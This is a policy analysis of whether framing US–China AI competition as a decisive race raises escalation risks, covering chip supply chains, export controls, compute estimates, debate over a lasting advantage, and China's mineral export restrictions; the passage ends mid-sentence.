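# Escalation risks in US–China relations from framing AI as a decisive race

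## Background: advanced AI, the chips it needs and the US controls on them

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and many US officials and AI executives say the two countries are in a race. They argue that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage, so the US must win and must keep China from getting the best computer chips. Critics argue that talk of a race, and the export controls it supports (rules that ban a sale abroad or require a government licence for it), provoke Chinese retaliation, make it harder for the two governments to manage the dangers of AI together, and raise the risk of war, above all over Taiwan.

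Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, argued for racing at a US House of Representatives hearing in April 2026. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), he said that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure will probably "win not just the AI race itself but the 21st century". Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, also holds that democracies must lead, and warns that authoritarian governments will otherwise set the rules and use the best models for large-scale repression. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, opposes tighter controls. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, summarizes this position as the view that such controls would only speed China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American hardware.

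### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A timeline is an estimate of how soon AGI or superintelligence will arrive, where "short" means within a few years and "long" means decades.

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build its successors. Rhodium Group treats it as a spectrum. At one end, the leading AI companies use AI for ordinary tasks such as writing code and tuning the operation of chips, as they have for years. At the other end, models would build the next generation without human help, which Rhodium Group judges not yet possible but perhaps near. Much of the dispute over chips stems from disagreement about what would happen then. Some expect full automation to give the frontrunner a decisive lead,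 while others expect its effects to arrive gradually.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Chips vary so much in performance that simply counting them is misleading, so analysts often convert the counts into "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a podcast that the Council on Foreign Relations published in summer 2026, the China analyst Jordan Schneider argued that compute matters more than talent or data. Rivals can copy one another's methods, pay people to prepare data, and even steal a finished model, but they still need the chips to run that model for millions of users, which takes far more compute than training it did. Schneider argued that over a decade, the amount of AI a country can use matters more than who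 has the best model this month.

### From blueprint to data centre

An AI chip passes through several companies in several countries before it is used. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes the sequence, which begins with design. Nvidia, an American company, accounted for roughly half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips.

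Most of these companies design their chips but have them made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips. TSMC is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are in Taiwan, which is one reason the island is so important in the dispute.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory, and TSMC joins it to the processor in a single package. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. There is little left for a newcomer to buy. Epoch AI found that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the supply by value that year, and a similar share of the capacity for the most advanced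 packaging.

TSMC and the memory makers depend in turn on chipmaking machines. The most complex of these, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, prints features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes it.

The finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work together. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. American companies dominate this last step too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The biggest US technology companies will spend some $670 billion on data centres in 2026, or about 2% of US economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

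### Why one step is enough

Each step in this chain needs the output of the step before. When only one company, or three, can do a step, a buyer they refuse has no other supplier, and being good at the other steps helps little. A state with authority over such a step can therefore hold back every later step.

US controls keep the advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, fits only about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Other controls restrict high-bandwidth memory, in which Chinese makers lag by two generations. Epoch AI estimated the combined effect in a September 2026 report. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, with each Huawei chip rated at roughly a seventh of the computation. Huawei's total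 computation would then be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the share reaches only 6%.

The US controls have not completely cut China off from foreign chips. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. The US also does not control every chokepoint. China dominates rare-earth minerals and magnets, and it cut off supplies of them to the US in response to American measures, as SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, noted.

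### How the US controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls, mainly through licence requirements. It keeps a list of sensitive goods, and a company that wants to ship one of them to a restricted country must first get a licence. An application reviewed under a "presumption of denial" is unlikely to be approved, while one given "case-by-case review" has a real chance. The government can therefore allow or block a trade by changing the standard of review, without changing the list.

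The Entity List restricts sales to particular companies and institutions. A seller needs a licence to supply them, even with goods that others in the same country can buy freely. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities in November 2026, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that investigators suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

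Both controls would achieve little if they covered only American exports, since a chip can go from a Taiwanese plant to a Chinese buyer without passing through the US. The US therefore claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if they, or the essential equipment in the plant that made them, are products of American technology or software. Advanced chip plants everywhere use some American equipment, so this authority can extend to chips made by TSMC. The US also relies on its allies to control chipmaking equipment, and several restrict its export under their own laws.

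On 7 October 2022 the Bureau combined these powers in a new rule, which added advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to the control list. The rule required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and for plants in China that could make advanced chips (for processors, those of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or later). It also forbade Americans to help such plants without a licence. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while those for plants owned by multinational companies were reviewed case by case. The rule also extended the US claim over foreign-made goods, including for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

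At the time, the Bureau gave mainly military reasons for the controls, citing weapons of mass destruction, autonomous systems and faster battlefield decisions. It also cited human rights abuses, and one official mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Bureau did not give a race to AGI as a reason, though people sometimes treat the controls and the race as the same thing.

Washington tightened the rules in 2023, and policy has shifted back and forth since. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the American limits, then let them resume three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. McGuire,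 who argues for keeping the controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, notes that the H200 was the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, defended the sales in a Bureau of Industry and Security release, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

The formal change came in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, within two technical ceilings. A chip's "total processing performance" (roughly, its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also certify that:

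- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result, and no manufacturing capacity that serves them will go to the Chinese order;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- the buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the US has tested the chips before they leave.

More powerful chips stayed under a presumption of denial, as did the H200 when a Chinese company wanted it for a site outside China. The same company could usually still rent time on such chips in a foreign data centre owned by someone else. Epoch AI described this as generally permitted in April 2026, and the Bureau moved to stop it only with a new rule in November.

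It is unclear how much hardware the January policy has delivered, because export licences are much weaker evidence of what China received than of what Washington was willing to allow. According to The Information, as relayed in Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026), the Bureau licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, sometimes after Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales over other agencies' objections. But *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having permission, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

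### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly five to nine months, and estimates change with each new release. At the April hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute put the gap at about seven months. In the summer, after a run of strong Chinese releases, Schneider put it at five or six, down from nine to twelve only two months earlier. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought it might widen to as much as nine because of the export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

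Comparisons of test scores make the gap look smaller. According to MeriTalk, Stanford's AI Index put the top US model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This probably does not contradict the estimates in months, since two models half a year apart can score nearly the same on tests that are fairly easy for both. China also has more contenders, with dozens of strong developers against three American ones at the frontier, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

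Measuring China's lag in months also doesn't show where its AI capability comes from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates what China could do with its own chips, talent and data from what it draws from the US through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If much of China's capability comes from the US, Chinese progress would slow somewhat whenever American progress did, so the present gap would be a poor guide to how fast China would catch up if the US paused.

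The American lead is much larger in compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is higher, at 18%, when measured by number of chips, because so many of its chips are weak.

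Other estimates differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) concluded that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China.

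Rhodium Group projected the ratio of compute installed in the US to all compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. If Washington strikes deals and lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the US lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and shrinks to 5 to 1 by 2030, or 3 to 1 if China's own chip production takes off. If Washington enforces strict controls and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it grows to 17 to 1 if Chinese production disappoints, but falls to 5 to 1 if production does well. The US lead in 2030 would therefore be about the same under strict controls with strong Chinese production as under loose controls with weak production. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030 or later, which supports the weak-production projections, at least for this decade.

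## What it means to call AI a decisive race

The importance of an American lead of five to nine months in models, and a much bigger one in compute, depends on whether AI development has a finish line. If AI develops like most industries, the lead is worth some sales and some military advantage, and it may shrink or grow from year to year. If there is a finish line, the same few months could determine which country dominates the other. People who call AI a race often don't specify which of these they mean.

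Calling AI a decisive race combines three claims. The first is that the US and China compete in AI. The second is that the contest has a finish line, such as the arrival of AGI, after which catching up no longer helps the loser much. The third and strongest is that the winner's advantage is decisive and lasting. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Two countries can compete for decades without either winning, and a country can win a race without gaining power over the loser. The Soviet Union did so when it launched the first satellite.

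Hardly anyone disputes that the two countries compete. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American governments of both parties have wanted to stay ahead. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, comes closest to disputing it when it argues that talk of a race hides how much both countries depend on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source software. But countries can share these things and still compete, as companies with the same suppliers do, so this is an objection to treating the competition as zero-sum.

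People disagree more about the finish line, or what would count as winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory from economic victory, and compares economic victory to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, took the economic view. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the framing, Sacks said the US would win if the world ran on American technology instead of China's. A country can gain that kind of lead and later lose it, so gaining it would not end the race. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

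If the race is to build AGI, selling advanced chips to China helps a competitor, but if it is for market share, selling chips is how the US wins. Much of the back-and-forth in American chip policy makes more sense once one sees that officials were using "race" in both senses.

### The conditions for a decisive advantage

The claim that the winner would dominate rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. For the US and China, this means that the winner could impose its will on a rival with nuclear weapons. American advocates of racing often use milder terms, such as "military advantage", but *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an online essay critical of racing, argues that they mean the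 same thing.

Getting a powerful technology first does not guarantee such an advantage. The US was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which then built its own bomb with the help of stolen American designs. For AI to give its first owner what the bomb did not, at least three things would have to be true:

- The leader's capabilities would have to jump suddenly. If they grew slowly, rivals would see the danger and have time to adapt.
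- Rivals would have to be unable to copy or steal the advance while it still mattered.
- The leader would have to be able to undo nuclear deterrence, for example by finding and destroying a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through.

The claim that AI is a decisive race requires all three conditions, so it is much stronger than the claim that AI will matter a great deal to military power. However, the conditions aren't independent, because a large enough jump in capability might also help the leader guard its secrets and defeat a rival's nuclear forces. The argument therefore depends mostly on how large the jump could be.

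### How the idea entered American policy

American officials first said that the two countries were competing, and later that the competition had a finish line. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the US was not prepared for China's progress. It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the US must keep as large a lead as possible. His argument doesn't require a finish line, since a larger lead is also useful in an endless competition.

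The October 2022 chip controls followed within weeks. The Commerce Department justified them on mainly military grounds, but according to some accounts, concern about AGI also played a part. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general worry about misuse of AI turned into a fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain what he calls "unspecified advantages". Transformer also reports that the belief in irreversible dominance partly drove the controls. But it reports that officials became much more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so AGI probably explains the later tightening better than the original rule.

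In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued explicitly in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world was at stake in the AI race, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Aschenbrenner also argued that a comfortable lead would give a country time to make its systems safe, which a narrow lead would not, and would then let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

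Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed something similar in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay from October 2024. Under this "entente strategy", which Amodei credited to a draft from the think tank RAND, a group of democracies would expand their AI quickly while denying rivals the best chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the economic benefits in exchange for joining them, with a superior military behind the offer. The plan needs a lead that lasts long enough for the coalition to bargain with it. (Amodei has since argued for slowing down, a change that a later section takes up.)

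A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put the idea in an official report, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. In January 2025 Axios reported that every private briefing with Biden's senior team had returned to the subject of China.

The Trump administration kept the language but changed much of the policy. Its AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, opens with the claim that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes the administration's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Although this is the language of decisive advantage, most of the plan consists of ordinary economic measures aimed at winning customers, such as removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction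 and spreading American technology abroad.

In September 2026 Trump summed up the idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan assumes without argument that someone will win and that winning AI means winning everything else.

### How companies promoted it

AI companies had their own reasons to talk about a race. *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the companies' part in the race framing. The Transformer history draws heavily on this paper, and Hashim edits Transformer, so the two are not independent sources.

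Companies were using the framing years before AGI became a common topic in Washington, and for very different purposes. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make the US fall behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used the same warning to argue for more military AI, and two of them won large contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI.

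More recently, the framing has become a standard argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. Politicians also make this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

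This record shows who gained from race talk, but it does not show that the talk is false. A company can exaggerate a real threat, and some of the people involved plainly believe what they say. The record also does not show how much the lobbying changed policy, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China.

Companies with opposite interests both frame AI as a race. Anthropic cites the contest with China as a reason to tighten chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Since "we must win the race" can be used to justify both selling chips and withholding them, it offers little policy guidance unless the speaker defines winning.

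### Whether the winner's lead would last

The best argument for a decisive advantage starts from recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems did most AI research, each generation would speed up work on the next. The country that reached this stage first would widen its lead while its rival was still progressing at the old pace.

A rough calculation shows how much this could magnify a small lead. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without a collective agreement to slow down. With that tenfold acceleration, a seven-month lead, the middle of the current estimates, would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. Six years is a serious military advantage, but it is hard to think of a period when a nuclear power could have safely disarmed another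 just by having technology six years newer. With a hundredfold acceleration, the same seven months would equal nearly sixty years, which would make a decisive advantage much easier to imagine.

Even then, the rival would reach the same point seven months later if it followed the same path. The advantage would last only if the leader used those seven months to stop its rival, or if the rival lacked something it needed to do the same. Compute is the obvious candidate, because automated researchers run on chips and the US has about seven times as much compute as China. China could therefore run fewer of them even if its models were equally good.

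In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite this result and take the possibility seriously. They also cite doubts from the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who point out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

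Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI with electricity and argued that general-purpose technologies transform military power gradually, over decades, through many separate improvements. The country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology widely through its economy, which need not be the one that invents it. This history is a good reason to doubt that a better model would quickly produce a better army. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do the engineering itself, because people did all the work of adapting factories to electricity. Submarines, sensors and missiles would still have to be built, though, and no model can do that as fast as it can write software.

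Espionage could also shorten a lead, since a rival that stole a finished model would skip the research that produced it. Chinese developers already narrow the gap through distillation. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, so theft would do little to reduce the American lead in compute.

Nuclear deterrence is perhaps the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect advanced AI to find hidden submarines or make missile defence impenetrable, while Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) also includes conflicting views. Some contributors ask whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance, and others ask whether it would mainly put destructive power into more hands, which would leave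 the winner less secure. Nobody can test these predictions in advance, and this uncertainty is dangerous because a government might act on the fear of a decisive advantage even if none is possible.

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, expects neither side to win decisively. In his Foreign Affairs article "The Myth of the AI Race", he forecasts two unequal AI powers. American firms would keep their lead in the most advanced services, while Chinese firms would spread slightly weaker, cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines, factories and infrastructure. Many middle powers and technology companies instead expect AI to lead to a multipolar world, according to Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*.

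Kahl's forecast fits what has happened so far better than the idea of a single winner. American companies have more compute and the best models, but China has stayed within a year of them despite four years of chip controls. Whether the forecast holds depends mostly on how much automated research speeds up AI progress. A tenfold acceleration would make the forecast less likely to hold, and a much larger one could make it wrong.

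Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the US gaining a large lead and using it as he hopes. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not go to war to stop the US from reaching superintelligence, and would then accept American terms. They add that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using its lead to work on safety, and that an American monopoly could put an American dictator in power. These objections apply even if the US could win outright.

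### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A race also needs a second competitor, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that there is one yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter, concluding that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

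China's main policy documents mostly support this view. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its priorities are to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and deal with the country's demographic problems. In the state newspaper People's Daily, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three made countries rich as they spread, and there was no point at which one country had won.

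China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This shows official interest, but the wording is cautious. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests usefulness across many industries more than a machine that outthinks people.

China's behaviour is better evidence of whether it is racing than its vocabulary. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize the country's compute, a step that a state programme to build AGI by the American method would require. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that China's foreign ministry has also supported discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI. Supporting such talks commits a government to little, however,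 and it could do so while racing.

China's 2017 plan set a date for world leadership in AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But these companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world, so making language models bigger would not be enough.

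None of this rules out a secret programme, although one on the American scale would need a large share of China's scarce chips. It is also hard to tell whether Chinese labs are holding back by choice or because they lack the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make no sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer chips and less money. Ng sees the focus on applications as a sensible use of China's strengths in industry and data.

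Both sides of the dispute can use this point. Supporters of export controls can argue that China isn't racing because the controls work, and that it might start if it could buy the chips. Critics can argue that a country with other priorities poses less of a threat than Washington assumes, and that treating it as a rival for superintelligence might change those priorities. Rendall and colleagues also worry that China may feel compelled to race, even if it is not racing now, if the American story of a race takes hold. They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China.

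The Chinese government wants to lead in AI, and some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but no public document or visible programme shows the state staking its strategy on reaching superintelligence before the US.

### Whether the words matter apart from the rivalry

If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, American talk of a race could help start one. This argument depends on a distinction drawn in 2018. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of a race narrative from the risks of an actual race. The risks it considers include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. A collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge warns that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Each government hears the other talk of winning and prepares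 for the worst, which gives the other a reason to do the same.

This is plausible but hard to test. Beijing heard Americans talk about winning in the same years that it lost access to advanced chips, so its reaction to the rhetoric is difficult to separate from its reaction to the loss of chips. An experiment can better isolate the effect of the rhetoric by giving similar people different descriptions of the same situation.

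Zhang and Dafoe (2019) came close to such a test in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on American attitudes. In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults, all of whom read that an "AI arms race" between the US and China was beginning. A control group of about 500 read nothing more. The other three groups, of similar size, each read an extra passage. The first passage urged the US to stay ahead and quoted a leaked memo about China "getting there first". The second warned of accidents and war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on the danger to civilization and the good AI could do. Everyone then rated two statements, one for more investment in military AI and one for working hard to cooperate with China.

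| Extra passage | Agreed the US should invest more in military AI | Agreed the US should work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 46% |
| Risk of war | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

Only the war warning had a statistically clear effect, and only on support for military AI. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes this effect as a 27% decrease in agreement. But the share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

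The passage about staying ahead had no clear effect on either answer, which is some evidence that a couple of extra paragraphs about the race change few minds. But every group, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of the race framing itself. It also tested members of the public in 2018, long before most of them had used a chatbot. Officials who hear the message for years may respond differently.

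*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so players didn't know when it would end.

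The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's behavior mattered more. In one of the fuller models, when the players were level and a player's own last choice had been safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round was associated with nearly double the odds that the player would choose unsafely in the next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

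These results support the worry that fear of losing makes people careless. However, Fernández Domingos and Han found them in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was significant in only one of the two fullest models. Neither experiment measured the effect of the framing alone. In this one, every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the results show only how people may behave once they are in a race.

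Polls can't isolate it either, but they suggest that years of race talk have had limited influence on the American public. RAND reported in October 2025 that a majority saw US leadership in AI as crucial. But in April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the US to be the AI leader. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but many Americans evidently want the US to lead in AI, though not at the expense of stricter rules.

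The Chinese public may see less of the race framing than American critics assume. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, including those by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. US–China competition is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned it, usually in passing. Among the pieces about Amodei's 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", 18% mentioned it. One financial news service translated almost the whole essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Writers and editors probably chose to omit this material, since the originals are freely available in China.

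Chinese specialists read the original documents, so the wording can matter. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line, on the race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The complaint was about the plan's wording rather than chips, though it is a single second-hand remark.

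## How China's mineral export restrictions work and what they cost

While the United States was limiting chip sales, China was introducing export controls on metals that makers of chips, cars and weapons buy in small amounts and struggle to replace. Between 2023 and 2025 it restricted gallium, germanium, antimony and 12 of the 17 rare earths, a family of chemically similar metals. How seriously to take the warning about harmful retaliation depends on how much damage these controls can do and for how long.

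### What the metals are for

AI processors, including Nvidia's, consist mainly of silicon. The restricted metals matter more in the equipment around the chips and in weapons.

Gallium combined with arsenic or nitrogen makes a semiconductor that outperforms silicon at high frequencies and high voltages. Manufacturers use it in radar, phone amplifiers, power converters, lasers and LEDs. Schnebele (2026) reports in *Gallium*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly minerals review, that many defence applications have no effective substitute for it. Germanium helps keep light inside the core of an optical fibre. It also lets infrared light through, so manufacturers use it in thermal camera lenses. They also grow solar cells for satellites on it.

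Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*, attributes 40% of American antimony use to ammunition and antimony-hardened lead, and 49% to a group of products that includes flame retardants. A distributor told Fastmarkets (*Antimony 2026*) that data centres need some of those retardants for their cables.

The most important heavy rare earths are probably dysprosium and terbium. Adding a little of either lets a neodymium magnet keep its strength in a hot motor, so electric cars, missiles and factory machinery depend on these metals. Samarium, another restricted rare earth, goes into a different type of heat-resistant magnet. Yttrium goes into ceramics, phosphors and lasers.

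### Mines and refineries

China's control over mineral supply is weakest in mining and strongest in refining. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) found that China was the largest producer of 39 of 77 minerals in 2023, although its share of world reserves was much smaller than its share of output.

| Material | Chinese position, 2025 unless stated |
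|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary low-purity metal |
| Germanium | Largest producer, but no reliable share |
| Antimony | About 36% of mine output |
| All rare earths | About 69% of mine output |
| Terbium and lutetium | Source of all US imports of compounds and metals, 2021–24 |

Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Bauxite contains about 50 parts of gallium per million, which collects in the liquor refiners use to dissolve the ore. Recovering it requires extra equipment, and few refineries outside China have found this worthwhile. The recovered gallium is 99.99% pure, which the chip industry considers "low-purity". Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016. Japan and Russia together still make about 9 tonnes a year, compared with China's 900. Germanium is also a by-product, mostly of zinc smelting, so a higher germanium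 price does little to increase the amount of zinc smelted.

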